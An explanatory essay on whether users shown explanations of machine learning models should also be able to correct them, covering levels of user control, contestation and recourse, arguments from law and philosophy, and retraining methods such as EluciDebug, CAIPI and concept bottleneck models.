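# Transparency and Control: Should Users Who Are Shown How a Model Works Also Be Able to Change It?

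## What it means to explain a model and to let users change it

Many machine learning systems, which derive their rules from examples, now give users reasons for their outputs. An email program can show which words led it to put a message in a folder, and a bank can tell an applicant what would have led it to approve a loan. Designers, lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether users who receive these reasons should also be able to change the model that produced the result.

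The email program is the simplest case. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) asked people to imagine sorting their boss's inbox with the help of a model that labelled each message "hockey" or "baseball". In the first of two experiments, the researchers trained the model on only 16 messages, and it labelled about three in four correctly. For some participants, the program also highlighted the three words that most influenced the label. It chose the words whose probability differed most between baseball and hockey messages.

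Suppose a message about a baseball game arrives, the label reads "hockey", and one of the three highlighted words is "Tuesday". The user can see that the label is wrong and that the reason for it is bad. Her options depend on the version of the interface. One version only lets her go on to the next message. Another lets her correct the label. This is instance-level feedback, in which the user tells the model that one output was right or wrong. A third lets her name the three words that should count and the sport they point to. This is feature-level feedback, in which the user tells the model which inputs or reasons should count, and how.

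An explanation is information given to a user about why a model produced an output or what it has inferred about the user. Transparency means that users can find out how a model reaches its outputs, whether or not they can act on what they find. Control is a user's power to change what a model does, for themselves or for everyone. A feedback channel is any route by which a user's correction or preference reaches the model. The sorter with highlights and no buttons is transparent but gives users no control. If it had buttons instead of highlights, it would offer a feedback channel without an explanation, and users would have control only if their corrections had some effect.

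The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) note that transparency has no agreed definition, and define it in terms of the information developers should disclose so that people can understand a system. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) treat understanding and control as separate elements, and describe people who are given an explanation but cannot respond to it as "passive observers".

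### Forms of explanation

Highlighting, as in the email sorter, marks the parts of the input that most influenced the model's output. The same method works on a loan application, where the display might rank job, salary and age by their influence, or on a photograph, where it marks regions of pixels.

A list of inferred interests describes the user rather than explaining a single output. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes Your Algorithm, which shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations. The feature launched in the app's short-video tab in December 2025, and by June 2026 Instagram had extended it to the main feed and the search page.

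Written reasons are explanations shown as text next to the item. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) shows one under the heading "why you're seeing this". Instagram now also adds very short reasons to some posts, such as "From Running", which means the post appears because running is on the user's list of interests.

A counterfactual explanation tells the user what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a bank that would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A program typically produces such an explanation by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse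 the decision. The bank does not have to reveal anything else about how the model works.

Any of these explanations can mislead. A faithful explanation shows what determined the model's output. The sorter's highlights come close because the model does little more than count words, but they are incomplete, since words outside the top three also affected the result.

### Levels of user power

What a user may do on seeing an explanation ranges from nothing to changing the system for everybody. In rough order of power:

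1. See only. The user reads the reason and has no means of reply.
2. Flag. The user reports that something is wrong, and someone else decides what to do about it. The "Report" button in Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings updated in March 2026, works this way.
3. Correct facts about oneself. A loan applicant gets the bank to replace a wrong income figure. The model stays the same and its input changes.
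4. Set preferences. Instagram users can type in topics they want to see more or less of. Since October 2026 Facebook users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.
5. Correct single outputs. The user changes "hockey" to "baseball", or taps "Not interested" on a recommended post.
6. Correct reasons. The user tells the sorter to ignore "Tuesday" and to count "inning".
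7. Change the shared model. The correction alters what the system does for all its users. Teso and colleagues describe a form of this, model editing, in which domain experts inspect a trained model's rules and rewrite them.

Neighbouring levels can be hard to tell apart because users may take the same action for different reasons. Someone who deletes "running" from an Instagram list may be correcting a false inference, or may run every day and be tired of videos about it.

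Users most need an explanation when they move from correcting a model's outputs to correcting the reasons behind them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who gets mail from a colleague, Bob. She wants his messages in the "sports" folder if they mention hockey, in the "project" folder if they concern their joint work, and otherwise in a folder of his own. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to "sports", the program can't tell whether she did so because of the topic or the sender. She could move dozens more until the pattern emerges, but that might be too late to be useful. If the program shows her the words it relies on, she can add "hockey" to the list for the sports folder. The paper's prototype, EluciDebug, lets people add words, remove them and drag a bar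 to change how much each one counts.

Such a loop is a form of interactive machine learning, in which a user trains a model by repeatedly inspecting its outputs and correcting them. In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary model-building by the pace and size of the updates. Each update changes the model immediately, but only slightly and in one respect, so people who haven't studied machine learning can steer it by trial and error. They count only systems that users consciously try to improve, which excludes a website that adapts to someone's clicks without their knowledge.

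### Contestation and recourse

Someone refused a bank loan wants the loan and may have no interest in improving the bank's model. She can pursue the loan through recourse or contestation, neither of which requires changing the model. Recourse means changing her own circumstances to get a different outcome, for instance by earning an extra $5,000 and applying again. Contestation means challenging the decision so that someone reviews it.

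Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's judgment that she would probably have defaulted. She pays off her debts, which changes both her likelihood of repaying and the bank's decision. An applicant who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

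Their formal version shows where a decision can go wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Ideally the bank would lend exactly when *y* = 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance. The bank therefore picks a threshold *τ* and means to lend when *p(x)*, the probability that she would repay given her true circumstances *x*, is above *τ*. It does not know *p(x)* either, so it computes *p̂(x̃)*, the output of an estimated model *p̂* on the data it has on file, *x̃*.

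Freiesleben and colleagues describe three grounds on which a bank that has rejected an applicant ought, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. Her file may be wrong, and correcting her income may put her over the threshold. The model's estimate may be arbitrary, which she could show if other models that fit the evidence equally well would have approved her. Or the bank may have left out a fact about her that overrides the prediction.

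The usual explanations supply none of the three. If a display shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances, she has good reason to think that the model errs somewhere near her case, but no proof that it erred about her. Huang and Grote describe a different limitation of counterfactual statements. Many of them are true of any one decision, and those that help with recourse seldom help with a challenge. Advice on recourse must concern things a person can change, such as income. To challenge a decision as discriminatory, she needs a statement about something she cannot easily change and the bank should not have counted, such as race, and the bank has little incentive to volunteer it.

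Contestation also needs a procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense under the published rules. It adds that challenges should inform how rules are made, so many separate complaints might lead to a change in the model. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) uses "contestability" more broadly, to include control over input data and audits by outsiders, which brings it close to control in general.

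### Personal layer and shared model

Alice's corrections affect only her own mail. If her employer used one sorter for the whole firm, her corrections would also move her colleagues' messages, including those of a colleague whose project is code-named Hockey.

A personal layer consists of the settings, profile or memory that change a model's behaviour for one user only, while the shared model is the part of a system that serves all users. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same division. Liao and Vaughan explain that a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, the numbers learned in training, whereas fine-tuning updates those parameters with additional data. One company may fine-tune a model, and a second may fine-tune it again for its own product. A user who then prompts the model for shorter answers changes only the answers they receive.

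The seven levels only partly settle whether a correction affects one user or everyone, because users can rarely tell from an interface where a correction goes. Instagram presents its topic list as applying to the user's own recommendations. Meta writes that tapping the X that removes a post from the Facebook feed "will train our systems to deliver fewer posts like it". That could mean fewer such posts for the person who tapped, a change to everyone's ranking, or both.

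Much of the dispute is about how many people a change affects. Kulesza and colleagues warn that users' feedback may make a model's predictions worse, and their remedy is unlimited undo. That is adequate when a bad change harms only the user who made it. In a shared model, the mistake harms other people, who may not know that anyone made a change. Users also have more authority over some predictions than others. Alice is the final judge of where her own mail belongs, but a lender can't treat a loan applicant as the final judge of whether she will repay.

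### The two positions and the evidence

Some people argue that users who can see that a model relies on a bad reason should also be able to correct it through feedback. They expect corrections to improve the model, and they expect explanations to frustrate users who can't make corrections.

The opposing view is that an explanation is sufficient once the user understands the result well enough to rely on it, disregard it or challenge it. On this view, changes to the model should be left to people who have the expertise to judge their effects and are responsible for everyone the model serves.

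Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers correct a model's explanations, retrain the model and measure whether it has improved. These experiments can show that a model is able to learn from good corrections, but they provide weaker evidence about whether ordinary users would supply them. Teso and colleagues note that research on model editing typically assumes high-quality feedback. Amershi and colleagues point out that users "are people, not oracles". They cite a 2010 study in which a robot learner constantly asked its human teachers questions, and some of the teachers reported that they had begun to "turn their brain off".

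User experiments differ in whether participants' corrections change the model. In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, participants believed the model would take in their feedback after 20 messages, but the researchers never applied it. This separates how people feel about explanations and feedback from how well the model uses them, so the results bear on frustration, trust and expectations but cannot show whether the corrections would have helped. Kulesza and colleagues did apply corrections. Their 77 participants worked for 30 minutes while the software updated itself and logged its accuracy. One group had both explanations and feature-level feedback and the other had neither, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference came from seeing the model's reasons and how much from being able to change them. Both studies used hockey and baseball messages and small word-counting models.

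Observing products makes it possible to study far larger systems under ordinary conditions. A company's own pages are good evidence of which controls exist, but not of what they do. To find out whether a slider or a topic list works, someone has to compare the outputs before and after using it. Without that comparison, they can't distinguish a working control from a placebo control, which makes users feel in charge but has no effect on the output.

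Finally, law is evidence of what organisations owe people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but does not mention a right to alter the model that produced them. Finding out how often people use this right, and whether they get a different decision, requires observation.

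## The case for linking explanation to control, and the case for transparency alone

The argument for letting users correct a model usually starts from a case like the email sorter's reliance on "Tuesday". The user knows a better reason, and it seems wasteful to stop her from supplying it. To reach beyond email, the argument needs five premises:

1. The explanation exposes a fault in the model.
2. The user knows something the model does not.
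3. She can say it in the terms the explanation uses.
4. The system can absorb the correction without harm elsewhere.
5. Users will bother to make corrections.

All five premises are empirical, and each may hold for some systems but not others. The fourth also contains a value judgement, because when users disagree, someone has to decide whose loss counts as harm. Together, the premises establish only that users' corrections would improve the model. To conclude that users should have the power to make those corrections, one must also assume that people are entitled to improve a system they use, or that whoever runs it should accept an improvement that is easy to make.

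### When the premises hold

Explanations are especially good at exposing a model's reliance on coincidences. A model trained on photographs may learn to recognise a watermark that happens to appear on most pictures of one category. It will score well if the test pictures carry the same watermark and fail on pictures that don't. Teso and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluation cannot easily detect this fault, whereas a display that highlights the watermark makes it obvious. But if the display is unfaithful to the model and highlights the wrong region, the user will correct a fault that the model doesn't have. Teso's team calls asking for such a correction deceptive as well as wasteful. They think some unfaithfulness is inevitable, because a display has to simplify and an exact explanation may take too long to compute while a user waits.

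Whether a user has information that the model lacks depends on the subject. Alice does when the subject is her own mail. A radiologist may know that a mark on an X-ray came from the scanner, but the patient probably doesn't. A loan applicant knows whether the bank has her income right, but she has no special knowledge of how well income predicts repayment among the bank's other customers.

People give a lot of feedback on a model's reasons when they can answer in any form. In a 2007 study that Amershi and colleagues describe, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations, asked how to correct its mistakes, and collected about 500 pieces of feedback. People proposed new features, changed the importance of existing ones and suggested other ways to extract information from the text. An interface that only let them reweight words would have prevented them from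 giving some of this feedback. Teso and colleagues point out more generally that many methods explain an output by the relevance of single inputs, such as words or pixels, while people explain things to each other in concepts. For example, a user may want to tell the classifier that a message is about arranging a lift to the game and not about the game itself, but no single word expresses that.

Harm elsewhere is partly a matter of arithmetic. EluciDebug, the prototype in which people adjust the importance of words, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. To choose between two labels, such a classifier computes

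log [P(hockey) / P(baseball)] + Σ log [P(*w* | hockey) / P(*w* | baseball)],

where the sum runs over the words *w* in the message. The first term reflects how common each label is, and each word then adds or subtracts its own amount. A total above zero means "hockey". When a user corrects the label on one message, she adds one example to the training data, which usually shifts these amounts slightly. When she changes the amount for "Tuesday" directly, she shifts the total for every message that contains the word, including messages she has never seen.

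Users find these side effects hard to follow. In a 2011 study of a naive Bayes text classifier, which Amershi and colleagues also describe, most participants made the model significantly more accurate, but all ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose which of thousands of words to adjust, and to understand why changing one word altered the predictions for apparently unrelated items. Teso and colleagues note that a mistaken correction to an explanation can also do more damage than a mistaken label, because it carries much more information, and that non-experts are particularly likely to make such mistakes.

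People will take on such work if they expect to gain from it, a point Amershi and colleagues borrow from research on people who write spreadsheet formulas and other small programs, mostly as a means to some larger goal. Alice has more reason to correct a personal layer than a shared model, since she gets the whole benefit of tidier mail. Correcting a shared model mostly helps strangers, although that does not always put people off. In a 2006 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, users rated more films when the site showed them how much their ratings helped the community, and more still when it showed them how much their ratings helped people with similar tastes.

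The computer scientists who use this reasoning differ in how much they claim for it. Amershi and colleagues are the most cautious. They think users often want to do more than label examples and that designers should explore ways to let them, but they conclude that more control does not automatically produce a better system and that some users may not want it. Teso and colleagues are more confident. They think users come to understand the model and can direct it, while the model gets richer training data because a few explanations are often as useful as many labels. They also endorse principles for such systems, including that explanations should be actionable and that the system should always honour feedback, since people may stop giving feedback that has no effect.

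Liao and Vaughan base their argument on people's goals. Someone who wants to improve a model or contest its decisions needs both to understand it and to have a way to act. They write that transparency without control leaves her frustrated, and that she cannot exercise control well over something she doesn't understand. But the goals they list also include learning about a subject and justifying an action based on the model's output. A doctor who wants to justify a prescription to a colleague needs the model's reasons but doesn't need to edit them. The argument from goals therefore supports linking explanation to control only for some uses of an explanation.

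### Disclosure and the power to act

The argument also has a political version, which applies to disclosure of any kind. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied laws that require companies and public bodies to publish facts about their products or practices, from restaurant hygiene grades to the toxic chemicals that factories release. They describe a successful law as a cycle. An organisation publishes information, people change what they do in response, and the organisation notices and changes its practices. If people ignore the information or can't act on it, the cycle stops.

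A US rule from 1983 made employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but it had little impact. The data sheets were very hard to read, and one study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of the information in them. Clearer writing would probably not have been enough. Fung, Graham and Weil attribute the rule's small impact partly to workers' limited choices, since many found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use other chemicals. A diner in Los Angeles who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can act on it more easily, by eating elsewhere.

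The diner has no say over the kitchen, but she doesn't need one because she can leave, and a restaurant that loses customers has a reason to clean. The cycle therefore requires some means of action, but not necessarily control over the thing disclosed. This matters most for systems that people cannot easily leave, such as software that sets their shifts or a benefits agency's fraud detector. There they need another power, which could be control over the model or a right of appeal. The chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* comes closer to a feedback channel, because it describes policies under which users supply some of the information through their own efforts, but the organisation still decides how to respond.

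In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption that people who can see inside a system can govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency, several of which concern power. People may become more cynical when a corrupt practice continues after they learn of it. Publicity works through shame, so it has little effect on organisations that can endure it, and Ananny and Crawford give the data broker industry as an example. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret information, and it can expose vulnerable people to intimidation.

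Ananny and Crawford draw on research into how children learn to argue that people come to understand a complex system by experimenting with it, and that looking inside is not enough. If so, a user who can change the sorter's words and watch the mail move will understand the sorter better than one who only reads the highlights, so control is worth having because it improves the explanation. Users could have this control through a personal layer, or through a copy of a shared model that they could change without affecting anyone else. Ananny and Crawford themselves, however, conclude that the whole arrangement of people, institutions and code needs scrutiny, and letting users adjust one model's weights would leave most of that arrangement unchanged.

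### Reasons for stopping at transparency

Some defenders of transparency hold that institutions owe people reasons even if those people cannot use them. Colaner (2022), in *Is Explainable Artificial Intelligence Intrinsically Valuable?*, argues that explanations are valuable in themselves, as well as for what they help achieve, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers three independent arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation. Right-to-know laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act have a similar basis. Fung, Graham and Weil distinguish these laws from the disclosure rules they studied because right-to-know laws treat public awareness of what an institution does as an end in itself.

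If Colaner is right, an explanation without a correction button is still valuable to the user, whether it explains a personal layer or a shared model. But that doesn't justify leaving the button out, because a supporter of linking can accept everything Colaner claims for explanations and add that control is valuable too. The appeal to participation may even strengthen the case for linking, since taking part in a decision ordinarily involves some chance of affecting it.

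Another practical argument for transparency alone is that someone who understands a result can rely on it, reject it or complain without changing the model. Research on recommender systems has long treated transparency and control as separate goals. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explanations for Recommender Systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve: effectiveness, satisfaction, transparency, scrutability, trust, persuasiveness and efficiency. Scrutability means that users can tell the system it is wrong. Because the aims can be incompatible, Tintarev and Masthoff ask anyone who evaluates an explanation to state which aim they are testing. A film site could explain in full how it compares a viewer with thousands of others, yet leave her nothing to edit. If it instead gave her a short list of genres to edit, she could correct it more easily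 but would learn less about how the site works.

The practical defence works only if people judge well once they have seen the reasons and have an alternative to following the system. Liao and Vaughan report that, in a series of studies up to 2023, explanations often made people more likely to follow outputs that were wrong. And a worker can't ignore the software that sets her shifts the way a viewer can ignore a bad film recommendation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about power that governs them and to challenge it if necessary. Transparency alone does not meet that requirement, but transparency combined with a way to contest decisions can, and people don't need to edit the model to contest its decisions.

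Users may also be the wrong people to correct a model. A patient can see that a diagnostic model relied on the shape of a shadow in her scan, but she can't tell whether it should have. A loan applicant may understand lending but still have a motive to tell the bank that debts don't matter. Neither problem arises when a model predicts the user's own tastes, so the objection has little force against most personal layers. It is strong against a shared model, but only if the system accepts corrections without review. A hospital could instead collect patients' remarks and let radiologists decide which to use.

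Auditors or campaign groups may be a better audience for explanations than users. *Transparent to Whom?* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Fung, Graham and Weil found that intermediaries were pivotal in US mortgage disclosure, where community groups were among the main users of the data. This favours publishing explanations widely over giving each customer a way to change the model, at least when the model is shared.

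Even competent and honest users may lack the authority to change a shared model. Suppose a news site let readers choose which topics its ranking system considers, and one reader in a hundred did so. The other ninety-nine would get their news in an order set by the few with strong views and time to spare. The site could collect proposals and decide on them by a published procedure, as government agencies do when they invite comments on a draft rule. It could also apply each reader's changes only to that reader's own feed, which would remove the objection except where one person's settings affect somebody else.

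Control can also shift blame. Liao and Vaughan warn that organisations can misuse transparency to move accountability and burdens onto users, and controls make this easier. If someone complains that a video app keeps showing her clips about dieting, the company can reply that she could have removed the topic. The reply has some appeal because people tend to think responsibility goes with control. Liu and Xu (2025) build on that idea in *Human-Controllable AI*, where they discuss "meaningful human control", a concept from the debate over autonomous weapons that combines human understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility.

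However, Liu and Xu also require that the control work. If a doctor disputes a model's diagnosis, the system must let her modify it, and the modified diagnosis must take effect. By that standard, a user with a placebo control isn't responsible for what follows, and arguably a user who would have to search forty menus for the right setting isn't either. The worry about blame is therefore a reason to make controls effective and keep the company's duties in place. This worry applies to both kinds of system, but more to personal layers, where a company can most easily present the result as the user's own choice.

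Another objection is that letting users change a model makes it harder to audit. If an auditor tests in March whether a lender's model treats women worse than men, the result may no longer apply in June if the model has changed. Ananny and Crawford observe that even an algorithm's source code, with all its training and testing data, would give only a snapshot of how it functions, especially if the system keeps learning. Corrections from users add another source of change, which outsiders might manipulate.

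A lender could answer that it already retrains its model periodically, and that it can collect corrections, test them together and release them as a numbered version. This keeps the model auditable, but users no longer see the effect of a correction immediately, which non-experts need in order to steer by trial and error. If the corrections are stored in a separate layer for each user, the shared model stays fixed and auditors can test it, but they learn less about what any particular person receives.

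### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) takes a position between the two. Vredenburgh gives the example of Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model to evaluate teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. She argues that such opacity threatens informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to act for themselves within an institution.

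Vredenburgh divides it into three abilities. Representation means putting one's interests and values to decision-makers, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule. Agency means planning around the rules to reach one's goals, which includes recourse. Accountability means getting decision-makers to remedy mistakes and unfairness, which includes contestation. She thinks people have a weighty interest in all three when an institution is hierarchical and they can't reasonably avoid it. Such institutions include the state and private bodies that distribute important goods, such as credit. On the theory of rights she adopts, this interest supports a right to explanation if people need explanations to protect it and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

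Knowing one fact about a decision is often not enough to contest it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint, but Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have known what to do with it. To contest such a decision, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

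On the other hand, people may not need a detailed account of their own case. Vredenburgh describes an Australian programme that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. After public campaigns explained the general method, recipients could correct the mistakes. Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions to explain which rules they apply, why they apply them, and what people generally have to do to get a different result. Since few people have time to learn how every institution they deal with works, she would also provide free experts and advocates, much like welfare caseworkers.

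Like the supporters of linking, Vredenburgh values explanations for what people can do with them. She writes that people denied benefits by an agency need both an explanation, to know whether to appeal, and an appeals process, to overturn the decision. But informed self-advocacy doesn't include the power to change the model. Vredenburgh holds that in public institutions, people have an interest in an equal opportunity to influence decisions through democratic procedures. In private ones, they generally have no claim to equal influence, only an interest in having the decision-maker take their interests into account. A rejected applicant could tell the bank that its rule is unfair and expect it to listen, but would not be entitled to rewrite the rule.

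Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, whether it covers a specific bureaucratic decision or is higher-level. They accept that explanations can sometimes serve important functions. If they are right, supporters of transparency have to justify most explanations by their results, which raises empirical questions much like those facing supporters of linking explanation to control.

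Vredenburgh's right to an explanation does not apply where the stakes are low, which excludes many personal layers. On her account, a film site owes nobody an explanation of its recommendations. The case for explaining them and letting viewers correct them therefore rests on usefulness, and it is a good case as long as the corrections stay in a personal layer. People subject to lending and welfare models have the strongest claim to an explanation, but the objections to letting them change the model are also strongest there. Giving them an appeal, expert help or a say in the rules is easier to defend than giving them control of the model.

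## Experiments that retrain a model on corrected explanations

A correction to a model's reasons can change its outputs by altering a number inside the model, the examples the model learns from, the objective that training minimises, or an intermediate value in a single prediction. Researchers have built methods of all four kinds and measured whether the corrected models make fewer mistakes. In most of these experiments, a program supplied the corrections, using information the researchers already had.

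### Changing the weight of a word

EluciDebug, the prototype in which people drag a bar to change how much a word counts, alters numbers inside the model. Its naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely a word *w* is to occur in messages of class *c* as

P(*w* | *c*) = [*F*(*w*, *c*) + *p*(*w*, *c*)] / Σ [*F*(*x*, *c*) + *p*(*x*, *c*)].

*F*(*w*, *c*) is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of that class, and the sum runs over every word *x* in the vocabulary. The term *p*(*w*, *c*) is normally 1, so that a word that never occurs in a class's training messages doesn't get a probability of zero. Kulesza and colleagues use this term to incorporate users' corrections. When a user drags the bar for "pitch" upwards under baseball, the program raises *p*("pitch", baseball), as if the word had occurred in more baseball messages. The real counts grow as the user labels more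 mail and would gradually outweigh a fixed correction, so the program also rescales *p* to keep it in proportion to *F*.

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, so that only the words matter. A message about a baseball game contains "team", "season" and "pitch". "Team" is 1.25 times as likely to occur in a hockey message as in a baseball message, "season" 1.2 times and "pitch" 0.8 times. The odds of hockey to baseball are therefore 1.25 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the sorter wrongly labels the message hockey. The user replies that "pitch" indicates baseball, and the sorter raises the word's probability by 20 per cent for baseball and lowers it by 20 per cent for hockey. This multiplies the odds by 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds, which reduces them to 0.8 and changes the label to baseball.

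Another message in the inbox is about a hockey club's sales pitch to a sponsor. The sorter originally gave it odds of 1.4 in favour of hockey and labelled it correctly. The same correction lowers those odds to 0.93, so the sorter now labels it as baseball.

The correction reverses the label of every message that contains "pitch" once and had odds between 1 and 1.5. It improves the sorter only if most messages in that range are about baseball, which the user can't judge from the single message she is looking at. If she had corrected the label instead, "team" and "season" would have moved slightly towards baseball along with "pitch".

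EluciDebug offers some protection against side effects. It shows how many messages contain a given word and turns a message grey when its predicted folder has just changed, so the user might notice that the sales pitch has moved. When Kulesza and colleagues tested the method with people, the participants' corrections improved the model up to twice as much per action as labels alone.

### Adding counterexamples

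A neural network spreads what it has learned about "Tuesday" over many parameters, so no single bar could control the word. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a method called CAIPI that changes the training data instead and works with almost any model:

1. CAIPI trains a model on the labelled examples and picks an unlabelled one, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
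2. It shows the user the example, the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation comes from LIME, a program that varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.
3. The user supplies the right label. If the prediction was right but the explanation was wrong, she also marks the parts of the input that should not have counted.
4. For each part she marks, CAIPI makes a few copies of the example, changes that part and keeps the label.
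5. It adds the copies to the training data and trains the model again.

If the sorter correctly labels a baseball message but highlights "Tuesday", the copies might say "Friday" or "Sunday" instead, all with the label "baseball". It is easy to see why this works for a linear classifier, which scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Two copies that differ in only one feature can get the same score only if that feature's weight is zero. Training on many such copies pushes the weight towards zero without anyone having to find that weight.

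In CAIPI, users correct the model's reasons only when its label is right. In the "pitch" example the label was wrong, so the user would have supplied only a new label.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a grey patch to a corner of every picture, and its shade depended on the class in the training set but was random in the test set. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 98 per cent of the training set correctly but only 48 per cent of the test set. With one counterexample per training picture, test accuracy rose to 82 per cent, and with five it reached 86 per cent. The program that made the counterexamples had the location of every patch, so the simulated user never missed one or marked anything else.

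The gain also depends on the model. In another test, two rules explained the training pictures equally well, and the corrections were meant to steer the model towards one of them. A standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, hardly responded, because it could satisfy the counterexamples while still using both rules. A version that favours rules with few features moved clearly towards the intended one. For newsgroup posts, Teso and Kersting used a statistical procedure to decide which words were relevant, and it selected about a fifth of the vocabulary. The corrections brought the model's explanations closer to that list, which might not resemble the words a person would choose.

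### Penalising reliance on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

*L*(θ) = − Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The index *i* runs over these parameters, *n* over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *j* over the inputs, such as the pixels of an image.

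The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the correct classes. In this term, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class.

The second term concerns right reasons. It penalizes the model for being sensitive to inputs that the user has marked as ones that should not count. Here *x*ₙⱼ is the value of input *j* in example *n*, and the derivative ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ measures how much the model's log probabilities, summed over the classes, change when that value changes slightly. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if the user has marked the input in that example and 0 otherwise, so only marked inputs add to the penalty. The number λ₁ sets how heavy the penalty is.

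The third term, with its own weight λ₂, is a standard device that keeps the parameters small.

Ross and colleagues designed the kind of test that Teso and Kersting later used, but with handwritten digits instead of clothes. Their network reached 96 per cent test accuracy on the ordinary digits, but only 55 per cent with misleading patches in the corners. When they marked the patches as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. They also added flower measurements to breast cancer data, so that a model could learn to rely on the flower measurements. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed those measurements from the test data. A model trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without them.

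The method can work with few marked examples. On small coloured pictures that could be classified by either of two rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Choosing λ₁ is harder. For a setting like this, developers usually try several values and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on data held back from training. But if the held-back pictures contain the same misleading patches, the model that relies on the patches scores best. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. If λ₁ is much too high, the penalty outweighs the first term and the model does no better than guessing.

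Ross and colleagues also found a method that doesn't require anyone to mark inputs. They trained a second network with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first had relied on most. On the digits, the second network recovered the normal accuracy even though no one had marked the patches. An expert could look through a series of such models and choose the one with the best explanations, which is much less work than marking pixels.

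More recent work on text often rewards a model for agreeing with human reasons instead of penalising it for using bad ones. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) adds the term λ Σᵢ *rat*(*i*) log [*rat*(*i*)/*exp*(*i*)] to the loss for posts that people have labelled harmful. Here *rat*(*i*) is the share of importance that human annotators gave to word *i*, *exp*(*i*) is its share in the model's explanation, and the term is zero when the two agree on every word. The researchers chose λ by performance on held-back data, so their procedure would not detect a shortcut that is also present in those data.

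Training text models on human reasons does not reliably improve them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews earlier attempts and describes gains in judging whether one sentence follows from another, including on unfamiliar kinds of text. But a 2024 study that used readers' eye movements to teach models what pronouns refer to found no improvement in most cases.

### Correcting a concept

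Highlighted pixels can be ambiguous. Teso and colleagues point out that if a display highlights a red sports car, the user cannot tell whether the model relied on the presence of a car, on its being a sports car or on its colour. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by making the model predict named concepts first. One part of their system turns a knee x-ray into scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. A second part computes the severity of arthritis from those scores alone.

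If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she changes its score, and *f* recalculates the severity. Her correction affects only that patient's result, because the model is not retrained.

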